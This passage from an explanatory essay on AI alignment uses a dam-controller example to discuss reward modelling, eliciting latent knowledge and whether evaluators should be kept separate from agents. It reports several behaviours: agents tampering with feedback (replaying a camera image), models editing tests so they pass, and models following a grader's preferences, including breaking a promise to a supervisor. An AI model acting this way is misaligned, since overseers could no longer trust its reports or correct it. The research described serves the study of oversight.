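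The resident's values are fine, but the training data contains a flood with a score of 100. Suppose the desirability model takes the whole world state as input and trains on many such nights. Floods score 100 when the camera's street stays dry and −1000 when that street floods too, so the best-fitting rule scores the camera image and ignores the lower town. If the planner then has to choose between putting ten centimetres of water on the camera's street and two metres in the lower town, it will flood the lower town. More labels from the same camera would reinforce the rule, and the model would be perfectly accurate on held-out labels.

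### Feedback on what people believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their approval then rewarded the wrong behaviour.

A second camera would probably have fixed that, but it would not have helped the people in a later study that Lang and Forré describe. They lacked the time or skill to check a language model's answers and programs, and overrated them.

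Lang and Forré propose treating feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the engineers know that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, the evaluator's approval is good evidence that holding the ball is desirable.

In their set-up, people care about certain features of a history. The list λ(ξ) gives how strongly each feature is actually present in a history ξ, and ε(o) gives how strongly a person believes each is present after making observation o. A third list, R, gives how much the person likes each feature. The true score G and the person's feedback F are then

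$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R, \qquad F(o) = \varepsilon(o)\cdot R.$$

Both contain the same R, so engineers can learn R from the feedback and then apply it to what really happened.

Suppose there are two features, a full reservoir and a flooded lower town. On the night of the flood the actual features are (1, 1), but the resident believes they are (1, 0) and answers 100. A calm day with a full reservoir also gets 100, so the first entry of R is 100. If the engineers match the flood night's score to the actual features, the second entry has to be 0, which means that flooding the lower town doesn't change the score. If they match it to the believed features, the second entry is still undetermined. They can determine it from one film in which the resident notices the flood. The resident gives that film −1000, so the second entry is −1100. The engineers can then rescore the original night at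 100 − 1100 = −1000, even if the resident never learns what happened.

Evaluators can therefore be wrong about particular cases while their feedback still determines the true score. Lang and Forré prove that this holds whenever each actual list λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of believed lists ε(o). When this condition fails, some change to R may alter the true scores without changing any of the feedback. In one of their examples, an evaluator reviews four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. A score that rewards security holes then fits the feedback perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code, whose security hole the evaluator notices, removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first hole.

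Prior knowledge about R can also resolve ambiguity in the feedback. In another example, a hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. A score could reward pressing the button in one layout and penalise it equally in the mirror image, and the two would cancel in the feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the engineers assume that people don't care which way round the scene is.

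This requires engineers to know which features matter to the evaluator, how far each is present in every history, and what the evaluator would believe after every observation. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has all this information. They show that a substitute is enough if it can express every combination of true scores and feedback that the real information allows, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity under the substitute.

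Their candidate is the internal activity of a large pretrained network. Research on language models suggests that many human concepts correspond to linear combinations of this activity. The engineers at the dam would run the network on the footage that residents saw and fit a linear score to the residents' answers. They would then run the network on the full record, including the gauges in the lower town, and apply the same score. Ordinary reward modelling often goes wrong by giving the model information during training that the human evaluator never had.

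The method works best when the information is missing from the footage. If a crack is visible but only an expert would spot it, the network may detect it when the resident doesn't, so the engineers have to make the network miss it too. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to imitate a typical evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the plan and report no experiments. A prompt may change what a network outputs without changing what it represents internally. Part of the mathematical guarantee also fails if residents only compare outcomes rather than score them. No version of the method can learn how bad a harm is if people never notice it in any of the films.

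### Concepts that the world model may lack

Lang and Forré assume that the features people care about can be found in a history. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, questioned this assumption in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People infer things such as a friend or a river from what they see and hear. These things are therefore latent variables, meaning quantities in a person's model of the world that the senses do not directly supply.

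Suppose a resident wants a friend downstream to be safe, not just to seem safe. The score should then depend on the actual state of the world, even if the resident never finds out what it is. But "friend" is a concept in the resident's model of the world. The controller's model might predict the river very well by tracking water and soil in a million small cells, yet contain nothing that corresponds to a friend. In Wentworth's most extreme case, someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, and it is unclear what an AI should do for that person if ghosts don't exist.

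If the AI plans with the resident's model, it gets the dam wrong because the resident doesn't know about the crack, but the things the resident cares about may be undefined in the AI's own model. Asking the resident to rank the AI's actions instead of their outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because people cannot foresee most of the consequences, and some actions have no place in their model at all, as genetic engineering would have had none in the model of premodern people.

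Behaviour does not help much either. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers their choices will never affect, so even a complete record of those choices would not reveal that concern.

Wentworth expects many concepts to have counterparts. The concept "tree" describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict others, so even a very different mind would have reason to notice the pattern. He calls the task of finding these counterparts the pointers problem, because a concept feels to its owner like a pointer to something real.

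Language models already use words like "river" and "friend" much as people do, which makes it easier for engineers to find the right variable in ordinary cases at the dam by asking for it in English. This may work less well in unusual cases, where the same word may mean different things to the system and to people. A system might understand "a safe dam" as one that will not collapse, while residents also mean one that children can't fall from. Even a system that understands the word "flood" perfectly may still have been trained to maximise the resident's approval.

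People already have some practice with concepts that have no counterpart. They sometimes discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they revise what they want. For example, a family that stops believing in a river spirit may still want the river left alone. An AI could try to learn how people would want such revisions to go, so the problem involves values as well as matching two models.

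### Carrying scores over to a new world model

The same difficulty arises whenever engineers replace the world model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects in its own model. If the agent upgrades the model, the old goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and argued that agents need a definite procedure for resolving it.

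One natural procedure treats each new state t as a blend of old states s and averages their scores:

$$U_{\text{new}}(t) = \sum_{s} \varphi(s \mid t)\, U_{\text{old}}(s),$$

where φ(s | t) is the share of s in the blend. Suppose the old model has only two states for the lower street, dry (100) and flooded (−1000), and the new one gives the depth of water in centimetres. The engineers need a score for five centimetres. They could choose the blend that makes the same predictions as the new state. In the old model, the shops close on the day after 90% of floods and 10% of dry nights. The new model predicts closure after 26% of nights with five centimetres of water. A blend of 20% flooded and 80% dry matches this, and its score is 0.2 × (−1000) + 0.8 × 100 = −120.

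But the engineers could have matched insurance claims instead. Suppose claims follow every flood and no dry night in the old model, and 5% of five-centimetre nights in the new one. The blend is then 5% flooded, and the score is 45. A planner comparing this outcome with an alternative worth 0 would decide differently depending on which prediction the engineers matched. To use the procedure, the engineers must judge which predictions matter, and they can't get that judgement from the old scores.

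At the dam, the engineers can ask residents directly how bad five centimetres would be. They cannot do this if the new model's states are numbers inside a neural network that residents cannot interpret. A better world model may then not fit the old desirability model, which weakens one of the attractions of the modular design.

More recent work asks which concepts survive such a change. *Natural Latents* (2025), a follow-up to Wentworth's post, gives conditions under which an agent can be sure that its concept translates into another agent's model. Take two water gauges at opposite ends of the reservoir, with readings X₁ and X₂, and let L be the water level. The level is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Once someone knows L, neither gauge helps to predict the other:

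$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid L) = P(X_1 \mid L)\,P(X_2 \mid L).$$

Either gauge alone is enough to work out L. The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation. It also gives a reason to expect other minds to use such concepts, since systems with limited capacity that have to predict some observations from others will tend to represent those concepts.

This supports Wentworth's hope about trees and rivers, but the guarantee holds only in principle. The agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and *Natural Latents* describes its conditions as a first step. Many things that matter to the town also leave little trace. Unlike the water level, which shows up on every gauge, a promise to a dying farmer may leave no evidence anywhere, in which case the second condition fails. The pointers problem remains open, and an August 2026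 post on the field's open problems still cited Wentworth's statement of it.

### Getting the world model's knowledge out

Even when the world model represents the flood, the desirability model has to get that fact from it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good. After some sequences, the cameras would still appear to show the diamond in place even though a thief had taken it. The network may represent the theft internally even though the predicted video doesn't show it.

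A possible remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using the internal state of the first network, the predictor. People would supply the correct answers in cases they can understand. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the simulator as translating the observations correctly and then filling in the hidden facts by reasoning within the human's model.

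At the dam, both reporters would answer "Is the lower town dry?" correctly whenever the camera shows the lower town. If the lower town floods while the camera shows only a dry upper street, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. A desirability model that relies on the simulator's description will score the flood at 100, even if it has learned the residents' values perfectly.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and get ten wrong because the camera footage is misleading. The translator's answers match 990 of the labels and the simulator's match all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

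More cameras would reduce such mistakes. ARC thinks installing many independent sensors is sensible but doesn't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. It also thinks it would be dangerous if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

ARC offered prizes for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes one that seemed promising. The simulator gives the same answer in any two situations that look alike, while the translator distinguishes them. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more, but a dishonest reporter can earn this reward by adding random variation to its answers.

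Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, made the problem precise. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. For a question about a hidden fact Y, given the agent's observations x, the answer y is honest when

$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y = y \mid x) \ge P_{\text{agent}}(Y = y' \mid x) \quad \text{for every } y'.$$

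In suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and has enough information is provably truthful exactly when it is honest. Rewarding true answers is therefore reasonable wherever people can check the truth. Questions whose answers people can't check are a problem, because the training reward can't depend directly on a fact that nobody observes.

Their training results show that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, training may produce either an honest agent or a simulator. Both earn the same reward on every training question, so a method that selects agents only by their behaviour cannot tell them apart.

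The second result rules out a guarantee but leaves open how often training would go wrong, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it. Real training algorithms favour some networks over others that earn the same reward. They might favour the translator when it is simpler than the alternative, but a very complex world model might make the translator the harder of the two to learn. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal workings. Lang and Forré cite studies in which a simple readout of a language model's internal activity predicted whether a statement was true even though the model's output was false. This works only sometimes, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

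Friedl and colleagues offer no solution. They assume that the humans and the agent share the same concepts. ARC regards mapping between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty, so the theorem shows that honesty is hard to guarantee even when that difficulty is assumed away. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI, a proposed predictor that treats people's statements as evidence about the world without assuming they are true.

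### An evaluator with its own access to the world

The town could avoid some of these problems by putting its own gauges in the lower streets and having the evaluator read them instead of relying on the controller's account of the night. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this idea on an AI agent that repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulation that the agent couldn't access generated the sign-ups in response to the actual website.

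The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. The first relied only on the agent's own report. In the second, a stronger model read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject anything without evidence. In the third, the evaluator checked whether simulated sign-ups had risen. Each method had three runs of six changes, starting from an average of 33 sign-ups.

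| Basis for accepting a change | Accepted changes that did not raise sign-ups | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 77 |
| Stronger model reading the text | 44% | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% (by definition) | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times. The stronger model was more selective, but it still accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected 38% of those that did. It once approved a new banner and a list of benefits because they looked clear and helpful, and sign-ups fell by 23. The files let it measure the page's length but did not show how users would respond to a longer page.

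In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having exactly three steps. The stronger model accepted no useless changes there, while half of those accepted on the agent's own report were useless. This is the study's best evidence that the missing information caused the stronger model's errors in the first task. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether each change had passed, without the sign-up figures, the average result was 110 instead of 113. The gain therefore seems to have come mainly from the decision to keep or discard each change, and much less from giving the agent the figures.

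Park and Choi conclude that a better judge can't make up for a lack of access to the world when the transcript doesn't show whether the task succeeded. The reasoning is convincing, but the experiment is a small pilot with one agent model. It used a formula with four inputs in place of users, and the size of the effect depends on the formula's weights. The researchers also changed their definition of a false success. Their draft plan counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition all three arrangements score 0%, because every useless change in the first task did damage. The new definition is more sensible, but they had not formally frozen the plan before collecting data.

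They also blocked every network route between the agent and the simulation, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that deliberately interferes with its evaluator's sensors.

Direct measurement can also reward the wrong change. The agent once removed the email confirmation step, and because sign-ups rose, the change was scored as an improvement. The model reading the text rejected it for inflating the count with unverified accounts. In this case the model had the better idea of what the site's owners wanted, despite having less access to the world. A gauge in the lower town would have detected the flood that the camera missed, but the residents would still have to decide what else to measure. Some measurements would also arrive too late to guide the gates. The simulated users responded instantly and without noise, whereas trout numbers may take years to show the effect of a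 release and also rise and fall for other reasons.

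## Deciding whether to separate the evaluation from the agent

If the town puts its own gauges in the lower streets, the evaluator gets information that doesn't come from the controller. The town could also separate the two components by training them on different data, keeping them in different networks, or putting different people in charge of them. A system can have any one of these kinds of separation without the rest, and the arguments for separation support some much better than others.

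### What "separate" can mean

The table compares five kinds of separation with the way developers usually train a chatbot on a reward model.

| What is separate | At the reservoir | In ordinary reward-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Training signals | Residents' judgements train the desirability model, and its scores train or guide the controller | Yes: human comparisons train the reward model, and its scores train the policy |
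| Weights | Engineers can change one network without changing the other | Usually, though both may start from the same base model |
| Causal influence | Nothing the controller does can change the desirability model, its gauges or the residents | Partly: the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, but the policy writes the responses it scores, and people may judge those responses in later rounds |
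| Information | The evaluator has its own gauges | Mostly not: both work from the same text |
| People in charge | The council runs the evaluator and a water company runs the gates | Usually not: one developer trains both |

Ordinary training therefore puts the evaluation and the agent in separate networks, but does little to separate information or control. Training on code can add new information, because an automatic check runs the program instead of reading it. But the agent may be able to edit the test files.

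*REALab* (2020), a framework for studying tampering, explains why reinforcement learning theory tends to overlook it. The theory uses the word "reward" both for the standard that defines success and for the feedback an agent gets in training. The agent can't change the standard, which here is whether the lower town is dry. But feedback comes from something physical in the same world as the agent, such as a camera, a file or a tired resident, so the agent may be able to change it. The theory assumes that feedback always matches the standard, which rules out tampering.

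### The incentive to change the signal

The case for separation has four premises.

1. An agent that earns reward from a signal it can affect gains by affecting it.
2. Engineers can inspect a separate score, correct it and reuse it with another planner.
3. A component can judge outcomes without having the power to act.
4. An agent that marks its own work repeats its own errors.

The storm morning illustrates the controller's incentive to affect the signal. Releasing half the water scores 80, and holding it averages −230. Suppose the controller's reward depends on the camera in the upper street, and the controller can replay yesterday's picture of a dry road. Holding the water and replaying the picture then earns the controller 100 in any weather, while the outcome for the town still averages −230. If the controller ever tries this during training, training will reinforce it.

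*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and Krakovna, 2020) showed that standard reinforcement learning creates an incentive to tamper with feedback when tampering distorts all feedback equally. In the paper's remedy, the operator rates an action drawn independently of the one the agent takes. If replaying the picture adds 50 to every rating, it adds 50 to whichever plan the operator is rating, so training does not favour the replay. In the experiments, the standard agents tampered, while the decoupled ones did not and still performed the task well.

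Decoupling breaks the link between what the agent does and the feedback it learns from. Moving the evaluator into another network leaves that link in place and may give the agent a clearer target to exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper system if the helper directly supplies the main system's training signal, or if the main system is aware of its own situation. Exploitation is less likely when the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects the main system's network for hidden goals.

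By this argument, a desirability model is about as exposed as an evaluator can be, because the planner searches for plans that the model scores highly. An auditor whose verdict is never used in training is safer, though some of the optimization pressure returns if engineers keep retraining the controller until the auditor approves. The first premise is sound, but it supports cutting the agent's influence over the evaluator, which takes much more than giving them separate weights.

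### Inspecting and reusing the score

Engineers can correct a separate score without changing the planner, and keep it when they connect a faster planner. However, the 2022 proposal *Finding Goals in the World Model* raises the objection that its own modular design may be less capable. On this view, training the parts separately wastes computing power, while end-to-end training lets the world model, the search and the goal adapt to one another, so a system trained end to end may be the first to reach human-level intelligence. The proposal replies that a modular system should learn from less data, because its structure already contains useful assumptions. So far the objection has held up fairly well, since most AI systems now in use choose actions with a single network.

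A related objection is that powerful search is too complicated to write by hand, so some part of the system would have to learn it, and that part might acquire its own goal. The proposal's answer is that a simple search can carry out a more complicated one by writing down a plan and repeatedly editing it, much as language models reason better when they write out their steps. One of the proposal's three contributors had expected modularity to make alignment significantly easier, but came to think that it only might, and that the problem was harder than it had seemed.

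Reuse also depends on where the score is located. Byrnes and Wentworth both use the human brain as a model for AI, but they disagree about where the score is located in the brain. Byrnes uses "value function" for the learned part that makes a thought or plan seem good or bad and so drives decisions. He places it in the striatum, deep in the brain, and the world model in the cortex. *My AGI threat model* describes an AI with the same structure, whose value function takes the world model's internal variables as input. This lets it assign a value even to an abstract idea, such as differentiating both sides of an equation. The reward function takes different inputs, so Byrnes concludes that the two functions will differ. A commenter objected that nobody wants them to be equal, because a value function should give the total future reward.

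Wentworth uses the same term for what a person actually values, which he treats as something the mind estimates. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* distinguishes learning from learning about. An adaptive system can learn to suit its behaviour to its surroundings without representing anything. People also learn about things, including their own values, and on this account the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about those values. Heroin breaks the usual link between reward and values, which would explain how someone can expect the drug to be intensely rewarding and still think it bad. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* adds that people can hold beliefs about their values without the values being physical objects, just as readers hold beliefs about a fictional wizard.

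Byrnes objected that something has to drive decisions. If that is a variable in the world model, something must have marked it as the one to pursue, and the world model might not contain a suitable variable. He argued that an adult's world model probably does include a representation of the person's value function, but that this representation is not the value function itself, just as a mental image of an arm is not an arm. Wentworth conceded that even people's best estimate of their values can't be what directly drives every decision, because people sometimes knowingly act against their values. He still thinks the estimate belongs to the world model, in a partly hard-wired section whose details he does not know.

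If Byrnes is right, a score can be a separate component that engineers replace, but its inputs are the variables of one particular world model. Engineers would have to retrain it whenever they upgraded that model, which is the problem de Blanc described. On Wentworth's view, the score would improve along with the world model, but engineers would first have to find it there. Engineers building a dam controller don't have to copy the brain. They could avoid both problems by training a desirability model on written descriptions, but they would then depend on those descriptions being complete.

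### Facts and values that do not come apart

The philosopher of science Eric Winsberg doubts that anyone can cleanly separate values from factual judgements. *Managing Values in Science* (Winsberg, 2024) argues that values cannot be "packaged for transfer", meaning that the public can't give scientists a list of values to use, and scientists can't give the public a list of the ones they used. He is criticising proposals for keeping scientists from imposing their own values on everyone else, but the reservoir design also depends on separating values from facts, since it gets its predictions from hydrology and its scores from residents.

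In his main example, someone asks an expert on truck movements whether it is safe to cross the road. To answer yes or no, the expert has to estimate when the truck will arrive and also weigh the person's life against the benefit of getting across. Asking the expert to "err on the side of safety" doesn't help much unless the person says by how much. If being hit is L times as bad as getting across is good, the expert should say yes only when the chance of being hit is below

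$$p^{*} = \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

Winsberg's argument has five premises. Values are precise relative weights. People may be unaware of the weights behind their decisions. The relevant outcomes include every later consequence. Values affect every choice a scientist makes, including how to simplify a model. And nobody can fully separate their values from their beliefs, even in their own decisions. The last premise resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that the same behaviour fits many combinations of wants and ways of deciding.

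He illustrates this with a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa. The researchers divided drinkers into five wealth groups and estimated that the policy would prevent 20,585 deaths over twenty years. With ten groups, the model could also have shown money moving between the poorest tenth and the next poorest. Someone who thinks that impoverishing the poorest tenth is terrible would want that detail, while someone who cares mostly about the lives saved might prefer five groups because the detail could distract from those lives. The choice of how many groups to use depends on values, including how much a harm in thirty years matters compared with the same harm today.

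The reservoir's world model involves similar choices. If it predicts average flood depth by district, it can't show that a release will put the poorest street under a metre of water, so the planner will never apply the very low score residents may have given that outcome. Values can also affect which options get considered. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that an agent's values can lie in how it represents the possibilities, as well as in its explicit representations of reward and expected value. For example, a planner that considers only gate settings will never propose warning the lower town, however highly the residents would score a warning.

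People also can't settle all their values before they learn the facts. *Project(ion) Management* describes a medical trial that researchers ended before recruiting as many infants as planned, because continuing would probably have harmed more infants. What they learned during the trial, together with their concern for the infants, changed how much evidence they thought they needed.

One defence of the design is that nobody has to list the residents' values. Winsberg identifies values with the utilities of decision theory, and a desirability model is an attempt to learn those utilities from thousands of judgements. The learned weights don't have to be exact either. Winsberg grants that a pedestrian who values their life at 1,269 times the benefit of crossing would still find advice useful from an expert who values it at 1,234 times. By the formula above, the expert would accept a risk of up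 to 0.081% and the pedestrian up to 0.079%, so they would disagree only when the risk fell between those figures.

This defence does not cover the values that go into building the world model. Winsberg thinks the best remaining prospect is for experts and the people affected to make these decisions together, but he sees serious problems with that too. Only the modellers can explain the options, and they may not be able to do that without bringing in their own values. It is also unclear whose view should prevail when the public and the modellers disagree. At the dam, residents would need some say in what the world model tracks. The engineers could also rerun past decisions with a finer model and show residents the cases where the chosen plan changes.

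### Judging without the power to act

The desirability model needs no control over the gates, no bank account and no internet connection. Its mistakes can do harm only through whoever acts on its scores. This is a modest advantage, and it complements the assumption of Leike and colleagues that outcomes are often easier to judge than to produce.

The assumption may fail if the planner becomes much more capable than the evaluator. Suppose the planner proposes forty small releases over a month, timed to shift a sandbank that protects the lower town. An evaluator that can't model sandbanks can still score the predicted result, but it can't check the prediction. Critics of using AI to supervise AI add that developers can't safely train a supervisor on real examples of complicated, dangerous plans, so it may not judge such plans reliably.

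Christiano has asked why this should affect only the supervisor. Developers can't train the planner on such cases either, so whatever allows it to cope with them might help the supervisor too. But the planner's errors may be easier to correct. If it mispredicts the river, the next day's gauge readings will show the error, whereas there may be nothing to correct the supervisor if it misjudges a kind of outcome that people don't understand.

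Another problem is that a preference-learning process kept outside the AI cannot draw on the AI's intelligence. Armstrong defended his synthesis of human preferences partly by saying that a smart AI would recognise that people don't want a world of total loneliness. A reader pointed out that, if a separate process produces the utility function, the AI's intelligence does nothing to improve it. Armstrong replied that designers would give the AI a definition of the ideal synthesis and acceptable ways of approximating it, and the AI would then do the approximating.

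That would make the evaluation more intelligent but less separate from the agent. The town would write the standard, and the controller would work out what the standard implies for its own plans. Designers who want an evaluator strong enough to follow the agent's reasoning can either use the agent's abilities and lose some independence, or pay to build a second system of similar strength.

### Shared errors

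A second system helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that the controller's own check misses 10% of dangerous plans, and that the evaluator also misses 10%. Let p be this miss rate and ρ the correlation between the two sets of misses. The share of dangerous plans that pass both checks is then

$$p^{2} + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two checks each miss 10% of bad plans and their errors are independent, 1% of bad plans get through both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through. If both checks always miss the same plans, 10% get through, because the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

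Developers often build the controller and the evaluator on the same base model, and reward models can inherit that model's biases. If the base model learned from its training data that hairline cracks are harmless, both components may approve a full reservoir behind a cracked dam. Repeated search makes this worse. When the evaluator rejects a plan, the controller proposes another, so the plans that pass tend to be those whose flaws neither component detects.

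Using base models from different developers may lower the correlation, although those models learn from much of the same text. Giving the evaluator different information looks more promising. In Park and Choi's website experiment, measuring sign-ups exposed the kind of useless change that a stronger judge reading the files often accepted. The fourth premise is therefore a better argument for using separate measurements than for using separate networks.

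### Turner's objection to aiming at evaluations

The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects the arrangement even when nobody can tamper with the evaluator. He gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Similarly, an agent that aims for high evaluations of its plans is searching for inputs on which the evaluator is wrong. This applies even if the evaluator is a hypothetical standard, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while.

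Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the agent. He thinks adding more evaluators only patches a bad idea. He allows for trivial exceptions. A score of 1 for one exact sequence of gate movements and 0 for everything else is safe to maximise, but the engineers can only write it if they already know what they want the gates to do.

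He doesn't object to evaluating an agent during training. Rewards shape the agent's thinking, and the agent may come to pursue what people rewarded instead of the reward. He also doesn't object to someone thinking of five plans and picking the one that sounds best. That person wants a good day and uses the rating only to choose. The difference matters because of how many plans each approach considers. If one release schedule in a million badly fools the evaluator, a controller that thinks of five will almost never come across one, while a controller that searches ten million will find about ten.

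Byrnes replied that Turner's alternative only hides the conflict. If engineers train a controller to value a safe town directly, it will value safety as it understands it, which may not be how the residents understand it. A plan the controller considers an ingenious way to make the town safe could be a disaster for the residents. Byrnes thinks Turner's criticism applies more to simple, fixed evaluators than to ones that keep learning and can mark a plan down for seeming suspicious.

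A defender of Turner suggested that aiming an agent at evaluations creates two gaps instead of one, because the evaluator may have the wrong values and its evaluations may also differ from those values. Shah answered that the sizes of the gaps matter more than their number, and that whatever it takes to instil the right values would probably solve most of the evaluation problem too. Turner replied that directly held values only have to be fairly good, whereas a single wildly overrated plan can ruin a system that searches all plans. Another objection to Turner is that considering only a few plans is no safer in itself, since safety then depends on how the agent comes up with them.

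Turner's criticism applies to the reservoir planner as described so far, because the planner selects whatever plan has the highest expected score. Limiting its search would help. Turner's own remedy is an agent that values the outcome itself. That requires a way to check which motive training has produced, and an agent with the wrong motive may behave perfectly as long as good outcomes and good scores coincide.

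### Whether separate modules have separate motives

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, present a method for telling such motives apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

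One such example is weak evidence, because a model may suspect it is being tested and act accordingly. The researchers therefore used further training to change what the models believed. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers in which the grader favoured one style of code and another party favoured the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law. The preferences had to conflict because a model told only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it, and follow it to help them.

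In the reservoir's case, one copy of the controller would learn that the scoring system favours morning releases and residents favour evening ones, and the other copy would learn the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{morning} \mid \text{score favours morning}) - P(\text{morning} \mid \text{score favours evening}).$$

The gap is 100 percentage points for a controller that always follows the score and −100 for one that always follows the residents.

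The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 versions, covering three neutral features of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over every other party grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between pairs of other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks.

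The promise task also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its work only by using that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed these roles.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
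|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, and a second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion did not make this checkpoint dishonest. It became much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Its good behaviour in that case seems to have depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

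To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The measurement mostly identified the party each version was trained to please, except that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, perhaps because the original model already did. The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

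This is good evidence that one training run made a model more sensitive to its grader, but it covers only one family of models and mostly short programming tasks. The models did not always recall the documents in more complex settings, which could hide reward-seeking there. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, although flaws in the documents would not easily explain why the gap grew across checkpoints trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints learn better from documents, and found none that accounted for the growth.

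The grader in such training is already separate from the model it scores, but the model can still learn to pursue the grader's verdict. Putting the evaluator in a separate module therefore does not guarantee that the agent's motives are independent of it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting high reward in the current task is only one of several similar motives that training could plausibly produce, and that the others carry different risks.

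A planner that runs a new search every morning has less need to predict what the evaluator rewards, because it can use the scores directly. But a practical planner would use learned shortcuts to speed up its search, and these could develop goals of their own. The engineers could try the contrastive test on their finished controller, but if it found no gap, they would still not know whether the controller was following the residents, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method gave reliable results.

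## Preventing the agent from influencing what is learned

The town will want its desirability model to keep learning after the controller starts work, because nobody can foresee every kind of flood. But the controller's actions can then affect what the model learns. Suppose the controller chooses which streets to survey about the water level. People in the upper town like a full reservoir, people in the lower town want it half empty, and a full reservoir is easier for the controller to achieve. If the controller gains from high scores, it will survey the upper town so that the model learns to score a full reservoir highly.

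### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analysed choices of this kind. In its example, a child wonders whether to become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent, and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal turns out to be banking and 1 if it turns out to be medicine. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

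Suppose the parents agree with each other, and the child thinks each career equally likely to be their answer. Asking either parent reveals something already settled, and the child expects to earn 5.5 either way. This learning process is uninfluenceable. More exactly, a process that learns rewards assigns a probability to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if

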